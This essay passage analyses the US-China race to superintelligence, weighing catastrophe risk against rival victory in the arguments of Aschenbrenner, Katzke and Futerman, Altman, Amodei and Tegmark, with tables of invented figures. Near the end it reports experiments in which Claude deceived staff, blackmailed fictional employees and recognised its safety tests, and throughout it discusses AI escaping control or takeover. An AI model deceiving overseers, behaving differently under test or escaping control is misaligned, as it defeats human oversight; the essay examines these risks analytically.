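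The phrase about billions of years suggests a low R. If lock-in deprived humanity of nearly everything it might have achieved, R would be close to 0. R would be below 0 only if life under the regime were worse than no human life at all, and Aschenbrenner never argues that it would be.

### Why the length of the lead matters

Developers control current models largely by training them towards answers that human raters prefer. This method fails when a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented and no rater can tell whether the code is safe. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve the problem in stages, by first aligning systems slightly smarter than people and then using those systems to align their successors.

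Aschenbrenner is frightened by how little time there may be to find new ways to control AI. He thinks AI might go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, so the old methods could fail before anyone has new ones. The first serious failure might itself be a catastrophe.

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a two-year lead could pause development for six months during the intelligence explosion, or give much of its computing power to safety research, and still be ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would have "no margin at all for safety". He imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs in a new system and want to delay the next training run by three months, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

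Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly a no-trade-off argument, because a longer lead is supposed to make both catastrophe and Chinese victory less likely. It is strongest for security. Protecting model weights stops China from catching up by theft, and it makes an American pause more effective, since pausing achieves little while someone else runs a stolen copy. People can support better security whatever value they give R. The argument is weaker for a crash building programme, which brings superintelligence closer and may not lengthen the lead if China responds with its own programme.

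To pause for safety and still dominate afterwards, the United States needs a lead at least as long as the pause plus whatever margin is decisive. With a six-month pause, it needs a nine-month lead if a three-month margin is decisive, and an eighteen-month lead if the decisive margin is a year, as the Gulf War comparison suggests. If the decisive margin is three years, a two-year lead is too short even without a pause.

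Avoiding defeat requires much less. If the United States is two months ahead and pauses for six, it falls four months behind. That might be fatal if a few months are decisive, but not if dominance takes a year. Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-month lead leaves no room for safety therefore depends on the fastest version of the intelligence explosion, in which he also thinks AI would be hardest to control.

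The next table uses invented figures to show when the argument becomes a trade-off. In it, restraint carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of victory by a rival. The effects of racing depend on the lead it produces.

| Lead produced by racing | Catastrophe | Rival victory | Racing is better if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 5% | 1, so for anyone who prefers an acceptable outcome to rival victory |
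| 8 months | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 months | 35% | 15% | −3 |

With a two-year lead, racing reduces both the risk of catastrophe and the risk of a rival's victory. With an eight-month lead, it raises the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and lowers the risk of a rival's victory by 10, so an advocate of racing has to think that Chinese dominance would destroy at least half the value of an acceptable outcome. With a two-month lead, the advocate has to think Chinese dominance far worse than extinction. The trade-off begins when the lead is short enough that racing is as likely as restraint to end in catastrophe.

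Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead, and he is probably right that the longer one is safer if governments would spend the extra time on safety. But this doesn't show that racing is safer than an agreement under which neither side builds superintelligence. He calls such a treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building a few more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a world without nuclear weapons, in which the first country to cheat could overpower everyone else. This is a good reason to demand strict verification, but whether it makes a treaty hopeless depends on how early each side could detect cheating.

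### The danger he estimated

Aschenbrenner gives no probability of catastrophe in these chapters. The year before, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he wrote that he "might put" the risk of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI at about 5% over the next 20 years, which he considered incredibly high.

If racing were responsible for all five of those percentage points, it would have to reduce the risk of a rival's victory by more than 5 points to be worthwhile at R = 0, and by more than 10 at R = 0.5. Someone with Aschenbrenner's estimate could therefore favour racing while thinking Chinese dominance much less bad than extinction, provided that racing substantially reduced the chance of a Chinese victory.

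But the estimate may not describe his view in 2024. In the same post he said he was less certain than most people in the field about when AGI would arrive, and that he leaned towards thinking AI would automate about 90% of work, but not all of it. By June 2024 he expected superintelligence within about six years. Unless he had also become more confident that people could control it, his estimate of the danger should have risen.

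Aschenbrenner was once optimistic about AI because he expected a balance of power, in which other AI systems and human institutions would keep a misaligned AI in check. He made this argument in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner 2021), where he commented on a report about power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He compared a misaligned AI to China, a power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people that its competitors already restrain. Carlsmith replied that rivalry between AI systems might not save people from losing control of their world, just as rivalry between people has not saved chimpanzees.

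In the same review, Aschenbrenner wrote that doom scenarios depended on special assumptions, such as a sudden leap in one system's abilities. Three years later he predicted an intelligence explosion. If one country can achieve complete dominance in a year or two, competition will no longer reliably restrain either China or a rogue AI.

*Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* attributes the dispute between Aschenbrenner and supporters of a pause to their different estimates of the chance of doom by default. If that chance is 5%, racing can add only a little to the danger. Someone who puts it at 50% may consider a small chance of a successful treaty the better gamble, though a failed treaty could also leave the world unprepared.

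### How far ahead the United States is

Aschenbrenner's two-year figure refers to the time between an American intelligence explosion and a Chinese one. Nobody can measure that gap in advance, and estimates of the American lead measure other things.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that the Chinese model Yi-Large had roughly matched GPT-4 on LMSys, a leaderboard on which users compare chatbots, more than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. That gap is the time between public releases of similar quality, while Vance's estimate of one to two years concerned hardware, infrastructure and talent. Only the upper end of Vance's estimate meets Aschenbrenner's requirement.

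Either figure could mislead. The gap between public chatbots understates the American lead if American companies keep their best systems to themselves, and it matters little if a spy can copy the weights overnight. Once AI does the research, chips may matter more than the quality of the latest model, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers. A month's lead would also matter more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

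### The commission's Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quoted the recommendation as a sign that Aschenbrenner's view was gaining influence, though they thought it had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

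The commission's goal was AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument is about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if another country built it first. Coming second would then do less harm, and racing would do less to reduce the risk from a rival's victory. The wording they quote also sets no condition on how long a lead must be or when to slow down, so the proposal lacks the part of Aschenbrenner's case that is meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

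The best reason for involving the government is to prevent theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, but also warns that a national project would be hard to secure. These concerns support government protection, which laboratories could have without a race.

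The need for money is a weaker reason for a government project than it was in the 1940s. The New Atlantis reports Aschenbrenner's figure that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American output at their peak. That share would be about $100 billion today, roughly what companies had committed to invest each year in the Stargate data-centre project.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman grant Aschenbrenner's premises but argue that these premises count against his conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Such a government has a reason to race, but also a reason to stop its rival from winning, by force if necessary.

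If an American superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would face a threat to its existence before the system was finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to military conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Aschenbrenner also expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous".

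Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to either. The United States might hide its project, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or China might see no need to attack because it thought it had a good chance of winning. That would require a close race, without the spare time that a healthy lead is supposed to provide. Preventing espionage would not solve this problem, because if China could not keep up by stealing American work, it would have more reason to attack.

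The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it both more likely and more harmful. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be a mortal threat if it escaped control. Like Scott Alexander, they think a decisive advantage requires AI to improve faster than the methods for controlling it. They add that rivals could match or sabotage slower progress.

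Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could end American democracy, because whoever commanded it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, and could stage a coup. Aschenbrenner uses this argument against private companies, saying a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. He trusts the courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain the government, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. But a president with robot soldiers would not need obedient officers either. His safeguards would have to control the machines themselves, and he says little about how they could.

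Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same, so imperfect verification would be enough.

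This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, because it produced a long, safe lead, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were worth more than 10, each state would do better to race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about this value. He thinks an unopposed American lead would be fairly safe, while Katzke and Futerman think that war, loss of control or a coup would probably spoil it.

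Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is the better choice. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control or dominate. If the United States regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, so that R is 0, it should build. Even if Chinese dominance accounted for the entire 20%, racing would be better whenever R was below 0.5. Katzke and Futerman say that, for humanity, survival matters more than American security. They hope an agreement would remove the 20% risk without requiring anyone to accept the 10% risk.

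They think such an agreement is practical because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They accept that no treaty could control civilian AI, but they think inspectors could tell it apart from a superintelligence project. Auditors, whistleblowers and devices built into chips could provide further checks. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make verification harder.

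A defender of Aschenbrenner could reasonably reply that Katzke and Futerman's argument about war assumes both governments are sure what superintelligence would do. A government that saw a 20% chance of a decisive advantage might spend heavily on a project and still not bomb a nuclear power over it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. China's leaders may also understand the stakes later than America's do, so an early start could create a lead before they react. This reply is weaker for the project Aschenbrenner describes, because merging the leading laboratories and building a trillion-dollar computing cluster would alert China's leaders to the stakes.

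The same uncertainty weakens the case for racing. If superintelligence has only a 20% chance of being decisive, racing reduces the risk of a rival's victory much less than Aschenbrenner supposes.

Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference might reduce the danger of war, but he would make it only after the United States was certain to win. China would have the strongest reason to attack before then. Once the offer came, China would be relying on the promise of a country it could no longer deter. An earlier offer, with commitments China could check, would help more, though it would give up some of the American advantage.

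### Whether the forecast helps to cause the race

Critics also argue that Aschenbrenner's prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Scholars of international relations call the process by which people come to accept something as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures *securitisation*. Whether people come to see a threat this way does not depend on the facts alone. A missile that killed five people across a border might start a war, while a power station whose smoke killed ten a year would not. The critics say that by presenting superintelligence as a contest for American survival, Aschenbrenner makes a secret crash programme seem necessary and a joint pause seem naive.

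History gives this argument some support. The scholar Nathan Sears, whom Katzke and Futerman also cite, studied how great powers responded to threats to everyone, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that they tended to fail when concern for national security outweighed concern for humanity. After 1945 the Americans and Soviets came to fear losing an arms race more than the bomb, and plans for international control of atomic energy collapsed. States did better with the ozone layer, and partly succeeded in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

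Officials can also believe in a race that isn't happening. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and Americans later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Leaders who think this way would find it hard to use a lead to work on safety, because they would never feel far enough ahead. The critics add that, by Aschenbrenner's own account, superintelligence may cost trillions of dollars. If so, governments could delay it by not funding it. Declaring an emergency would release the money and leave safety researchers less time than they might otherwise have had.

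A defender can reply that if superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner believes, governments will notice its military value with or without him, and that a project started early and carefully would be safer than one started in a panic. The causation in Sears's cases may also run the other way. States probably cooperated over the ozone layer partly because replacing some chemicals cost them little, and failed to cooperate over the bomb partly because each had good reason to fear the other. If so, the conflict led to the talk of national security. Such talk also does not rule out cooperation, since states shared nuclear safety devices during the Cold War.

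The essay seems to have had some influence. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits it with making the idea of a national project mainstream, and the commission made its recommendation five months after the essay, though the timing doesn't prove that the essay led to it. Aschenbrenner could have avoided much of the objection by separating his proposals. A government can guard model weights against theft without announcing a race to superintelligence, and better security would be just as useful if the United States later chose to negotiate.

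## Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in 2024: a coalition of democracies

Aschenbrenner wanted the American government to take charge of building superintelligence. Within five months of his essay, the heads of two AI companies proposed that a coalition of democracies win the race, with private companies still building the technology. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made his case in the *Washington Post* in July 2024, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made his in October. Neither quantified the danger that the race itself would add.

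### Altman's two futures

*Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described two possible futures, writing that "there is no third option." In the first, the United States and its allies develop AI that spreads its benefits and is open to many people. In the second, governments or movements that reject those countries' values use AI to cement and expand their power.

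He thought the second future was a real possibility. The United States was ahead, but he considered its continued leadership "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to catch up. He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

Axios (2024), which interviewed Altman the day before the article appeared, quoted the harms he expected from authoritarian regimes. They would keep AI's medical, scientific and educational benefits to themselves, force American and other companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

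Altman asked for four policies:

- Companies and the government should protect data centres, training data and model weights from hackers.
- The United States should build far more data centres and power plants. Altman compared them to the early broadband networks that kept the country at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
- Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code companies may keep in data centres abroad.
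- Countries should create institutions to set norms for AI. His models were the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses.

These policies would affect the two risks differently. An agency like the IAEA might lower the risk of catastrophe. As in Aschenbrenner's plan, better security would hinder a rival without speeding up AI, while more data centres and power plants would bring powerful systems sooner, so they are the most likely to involve a trade-off between the two risks.

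Altman doesn't acknowledge one. Ma reports that Altman thought the world could get the most from AI and keep its risks small only if the democratic vision prevailed. If he is right, the same policies reduce both dangers, and there is no need to ask how bad authoritarian rule would be. But that depends on democracies using their lead to be careful, and a coalition that expects rivals to overtake it at any moment may not feel able to do so.

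It is also hard to tell how bad he thinks a rival's victory would be. Stolen data, surveillance and cyberattacks are grave harms, but people already live with them, and a world with more of them could still be much better than extinction. The word "cement" may mean lock-in, which would lower R, but he doesn't say whether he means a few decades of Chinese leadership or a permanent order.

Critics noted that Altman's proposals would help OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future and urges US* called his worries reasonable but compared his requests to a wish list for raising OpenAI's profits. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* read him as hinting that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. His argument could still be correct, but his self-interest is a reason to want the missing estimates.

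### The futures Altman left out

People control AI in both of Altman's futures. He leaves out catastrophe, in which nobody controls it, and coexistence, in which democracies and dictatorships both have powerful AI and neither dominates. Coexistence has a precedent in the decades when the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons. Altman's proposal for an agency like the IAEA, which the Soviet Union helped found, seems to depend on coexistence, because inspectors are of little use unless rivals let them in.

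The omissions make a policy look better than it is. If there are only two futures, anything that makes a democratic lead more likely must make authoritarian victory less likely by the same amount. The invented figures below give an example with four futures.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies lead | 30% | 60% |
| Coexistence | 50% | 20% |
| Rival victory | 15% | 8% |
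| Catastrophe | 5% | 12% |

The policy cuts the chance of rival victory by 7 points and adds 7 points of catastrophe risk, so it is worthwhile only if R is below 0. Most of the extra democratic leadership replaces coexistence, which was already acceptable. Someone who knew only that the policy doubled the chance of a democratic lead, and who believed the only alternative was rival victory, would conclude that it cut the chance of rival victory from 70% to 40%. An advocate might reply that a world led by democracies is much better than one of wary rivals. That may be true, but then the policy's main benefit isn't preventing authoritarian rule.

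Altman may have meant only that somebody has to be ahead, and that if the democracies aren't, the dictatorships will be. This is nearly a truism, but it doesn't support his conclusion, because a country can be six months ahead without ruling anyone.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI (2025) used the same contrast in its March 2025 recommendations to the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan. Its stated aim was "freedom of intelligence", the freedom to use and benefit from AI as it advances. OpenAI wrote that American companies were approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake them by 2030. It said a good plan could ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would continue to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI".

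OpenAI proposed five strategies, which The American Bazaar listed as covering regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and government use of AI. The export strategy was meant to spread "democratic AI", and Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* reported that OpenAI wanted to sort countries into tiers partly by their commitment to it. OpenAI also asked for protection from state laws on AI, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. Three months later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) gave Europeans a similar warning about China's "autocratic version of AI".

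"Democratic AI" can mean AI built by a company in a democracy, AI that expresses liberal values, or AI whose use voters can control. OpenAI's phrasing encourages readers to assume that a system with one of these properties has the others. But an American system could escape its makers' control, or help an American president stage a coup, even if the country was democratic when the company trained it.

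The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, complained that OpenAI "went full jingoism in the first paragraph", and wrote that an unkind reader would call much of the document corporate propaganda. Rivalry with China is a poor general argument for whatever a company wants, and each request needs its own estimate of how much it would affect the race. Suppose that exempting developers from state safety laws would save them a few weeks, cutting the chance of Chinese victory by 0.1 percentage points, but would add 0.2 points of catastrophe risk. The exemption would then be worthwhile only if R were below −1. If the laws did nothing for safety, even the 0.1-point reduction would be a good reason to get rid of them.

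### Amodei's entente

Amodei gives a fuller plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines the five to ten years after the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. He thinks it could cure most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. But he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace in the same way, since autocrats can use it for propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

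To get it, he proposes an *entente*, a coalition of democracies that would act roughly as follows:

1. It secures its own supply of chips and the other things AI needs.
2. It scales quickly, which means building bigger and more capable systems as fast as it can.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and to the equipment for making them.
4. It uses the resulting lead to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
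5. It offers a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would be better off if they stopped competing with the democracies and took the benefits than if they fought a superior opponent.

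Amodei says in a footnote that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the same plan. In the essay, he presents the plan as his own current guess at the best approach. Other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), have since recommended something quite different in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. They say this is not a strategy for winning the race.

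Amodei hopes that the democracies could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. The result might be what he calls an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's prediction of a final triumph for liberal democracy seemed plausible. Amodei also hopes for change inside dictatorships, where the coalition could provide information and AI services that autocrats cannot block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

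Amodei goes further than Aschenbrenner, who would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Under Amodei's bargain, adversaries would only have to stop competing, but he also wants to prevent human rights abuses within their borders and expects free information to weaken their governments. China's leaders could reasonably see the offer as a slower way of losing power. In the 2016 race model, teams that fear each other's success more take less care over safety, so a plan that makes defeat worse for Beijing could make the Chinese project more reckless.

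### What Amodei says about the risks

Amodei describes the entente without estimating the risk of catastrophe or discussing whether scaling quickly would increase it. He opens the essay by saying that most people underestimate how bad AI's risks could be, but his subject is what the world might look like "if everything goes right". He left the dangers mostly to other work, including a 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel.

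An essay can reasonably assume that AI will behave well when it predicts medical progress, such as how fast AI could cure cancer. But the entente is advice about what to do before anyone knows whether things will go well. If scaling quickly makes a good outcome less likely, an essay that assumes success leaves out the main drawback of its own recommendation.

Amodei says more about the chance that democracy will lose. He writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is not guaranteed and is "perhaps not even likely". Democracy could fail to triumph because the world settled into a long stalemate, which counts as coexistence, so he doesn't necessarily put the chance of rival victory above 50%. He also doesn't say whether these are the odds with or without the entente, so the remark doesn't show how much the entente would help.

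Amodei writes that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate", but he doesn't compare it with extinction, which many people would describe the same way. The phrase suggests a low R, but it is compatible with both 0.3 and −3, which would justify very different amounts of added catastrophe risk.

He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because experiments, factories and human institutions limit how fast things can change. This assumption affects both probabilities. Slower progress would give researchers more time to notice and correct misalignment. It would also give rivals more time to recover, and make it harder to turn a brief lead into military superiority.

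### Tegmark's reply

Within days, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also studies AI safety, published a reply, *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He calls the entente a delusion and objects to the words "scaling quickly", which he takes to mean racing to build AGI. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either one builds it.

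His reason is that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He says most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, and he compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other components, and considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He says any company that claims to have a plan it must keep secret is lying, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control its AI.

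In the break-even formula, this is a claim that racing adds a large risk of catastrophe and averts only a tiny risk of a rival's victory. If nobody can control AGI, nobody can use it to dominate the world. Beating China to AGI would then avert no risk of a Chinese victory, so no value of R, however low, would justify racing, even for someone who would rather die than live under Chinese rule.

Tegmark argues more persuasively that no one can guarantee control of AGI than that control will almost certainly fail. Airlines and reactor operators have to show that accidents are extremely rare, and AI companies cannot do that for AGI. But the lack of such proof doesn't show that a system will escape. He points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over but, unlike him, predict that they will keep control. Even if that prediction is wrong, it isn't necessarily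 delusional.

### Is China going to build it anyway?

The best defence of the entente incorporates much of Tegmark's pessimism. Its premises are that control is uncertain and that China will build AGI whether or not the democracies do. Several commenters on *The Hopium Wars* made versions of this argument. One wrote that if the United States is very confident that China will race regardless, racing could be its best strategy even if an AI takeover is highly likely.

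The next table shows why, again with invented figures. If the democracies race, someone is sure to build AGI, and the democracies have an 80% chance of building it first. If they hold back, either China builds it or nobody does. Whoever builds it has the same chance of keeping control.

| Chance that the builder keeps control | Chance that China builds it if the democracies hold back | Added catastrophe risk | Averted rival-victory risk | Racing is better if R is below |
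|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 45 points | 3 points | −14 |
| 10% | 95% | 4.5 points | 7.5 points | 0.4 |
| 90% | 50% | 5 points | 27 points | 0.81 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.5 points | 67.5 points | 0.99 |

Tegmark's view resembles the top row, where only someone who thought Chinese rule many times worse than extinction would race. The defence of the entente holds in the second row, even though control fails nine times out of ten. China is almost certain to go ahead, so the world is probably doomed whether or not the democracies race, but racing at least makes it more likely that a democracy will own the AGI in the rare case that it can be controlled.

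The table favors racing because its figures leave out any carelessness that a race might cause. If racing lowered the chance of control from 90% to 70%, the threshold in the third row would fall from 0.81 to 0.19.

The second row also describes an odd situation, because China's leaders would be foolish to build AGI if they knew that control was that unlikely. Tegmark makes this point in the comments. He thinks each government would stop uncontrollable AGI at home in its own interest, without a treaty, and that neither has done so yet because its leaders have not understood the danger. A critic replied that leaders may well accept some risk of losing control if the alternative is that the other side takes over. They could also impose safety standards on commercial products while secretly building AGI for their armed forces. So restraint without a treaty requires leaders on both sides to believe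 that AGI is very likely to be uncontrollable, and Tegmark and Amodei disagree about whether it is.

### The exchange about permanent dictatorship

Another commenter, Noosphere89, made the comparison that Amodei had avoided. He thought the dispute depended on whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. He put Amodei's estimate of doom at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it.

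If the entente cut the chance of permanent authoritarianism from 60% to 30% but added 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk, it would be worthwhile whenever R was below 0.67. These numbers are an outsider's guesses, but they show how Amodei could support the entente without thinking dictatorship worse than death.

Tegmark answered that building AGI without a convincing plan to control it would still be crazy, for America or for China. He said both could develop increasingly powerful AI that they did control, and deter each other as nuclear powers do now. Altman's two futures leave out this kind of coexistence. Tegmark's answer shows that there are choices besides racing and letting China race alone, though it doesn't show that racing is the worse of those two.

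Another reply pointed out that permanent authoritarianism is possible only if people keep control of AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance of dictatorship if they do. The overall chance is then 63% if control is 90% likely, but only 7% if control is 10% likely. Two people who agree about how dangerous dictators with AI would be could therefore still disagree about the entente.

### Tool AI and chip controls

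Tegmark's alternative is *tool AI*, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. Countries would set national safety standards, develop every tool that met them, and keep AGI off the market until its makers could quantify its safety, as regulators do with unapproved drugs. He would also restrict the development of AGI. The United States and China would then have a shared interest in pressing other countries to adopt similar rules. He expects both to gain far more from this than either could from dominating the other.

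Commenters objected that the definition assumes what needs proving. Showing that people can control a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is easy, but showing this for a general assistant, which is what customers want, is much harder. A controllable assistant could also help someone build an uncontrollable AGI. Tegmark replied that companies would have to demonstrate safety and that sensible standards would ban assistants with no restrictions at all. Another commenter expected cheaper hardware and better algorithms to make it possible to run AGI on home computers in about ten years, when enforcement would require extraordinary surveillance. If so, tool AI would only delay the danger, though ten more years of safety research could be very valuable.

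The entente's supporters have one answer to Tegmark that doesn't depend on predicting what China will do. He objects to scaling quickly, but the entente also includes denying chips to rivals, which a coalition could do without scaling quickly. Chip controls slow the rival's project without making the coalition's own systems more dangerous. The democracies could then use part of their longer lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner recommends. But the controls might also convince Beijing that the democracies mean to keep it permanently weak, which would make a joint halt harder to negotiate. Amodei's strategy combines chip denial with fast scaling, but a coalition that scaled as fast as it could would use up the time it gained from chip controls.

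## Anthropic and Amodei in 2026: preventing a Chinese lead and asking for a slower pace

Amodei proposed the entente in 2024 without discussing whether scaling quickly would make AI more dangerous. He took up that question in January 2026, and by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down, though he still insisted that China must not take the lead. He explained his reasoning in four essays that year. Anthropic, which he heads and which makes the Claude models, published a policy paper on the same subject in May.

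### How AI could entrench autocracy

Amodei published the essay on January 26. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A national security adviser would worry that this country had hostile aims of its own, that terrorists might hire its citizens, and that a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. The country might also put millions out of work, or change the world so fast that new dangers appeared.

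Amodei takes the danger of AI with hostile aims seriously, though he doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds. He describes laboratory experiments in which Claude deceived Anthropic's employees or blackmailed fictional ones. He also admits that one Claude model could recognise some of its safety tests, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

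Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks AI could free dictators from depending on people who might refuse orders. Four uses of AI worry him most:

- Millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen.
- A surveillance system could break into most of the world's computers, read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly.
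- A personal AI agent that had known someone for years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than today's propaganda.
- An AI adviser, a "virtual Bismarck", could plan the government's diplomacy and military strategy.

A government could use the same tools abroad. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. Like Aschenbrenner, he is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. He adds that a government might take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda without giving them a clear moment to retaliate. Only comparable AI could defend a country, and since each generation of AI helps to build the next, a country that falls behind might never catch up.

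Amodei ranks the actors he fears by severity. The CCP comes first because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and high-tech surveillance. Democracies with advanced AI come second because weapons that need few human operators could let their leaders get around the usual checks on their power. Undemocratic countries with large data centres come third and AI companies fourth, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say". He still wants to arm democracies with AI, within limits, and compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

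Amodei writes of an "existential imperative" to stop the CCP taking the lead. His earlier essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* similarly called chip controls "existentially important". The newer phrase means that preventing a Chinese lead justifies great sacrifices. It could refer to the survival of democracy or of humanity, and on either reading it is unclear whether he would prefer extinction to Chinese rule.

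Amodei warns that even if no country dominates, the world might split into autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government permanently repressing its own people. This argument fits badly with the scale used here, which counts such a stand-off as coexistence and gives it a value of 1. If he valued the stand-off at 0.7 and rival victory (R) at 0.4, replacing a Chinese victory with a stand-off would gain only 0.3, half the 0.6 given by the formula.

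### Dictatorship and mass murder

Amodei discusses lone attackers and terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons, and he thinks a major attack could kill millions. He then turns to autocracy and writes that people should worry "likely substantially more" about the use of AI to seize power.

In a footnote, Amodei explains that he fears large actors seizing power and small actors carrying out major attacks because seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, whereas a weak attacker can cause enormous destruction if defence is difficult. He doesn't say which he thinks is more likely or which would be worse, though worry usually depends on both.

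Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack that destroys 1% of the value of an acceptable outcome, and a 5% chance of a rival victory with R at 0.9, which would lose only a tenth of that value. The rival victory is less likely, but its expected loss is five times as large, so someone with these estimates could write Amodei's sentence.

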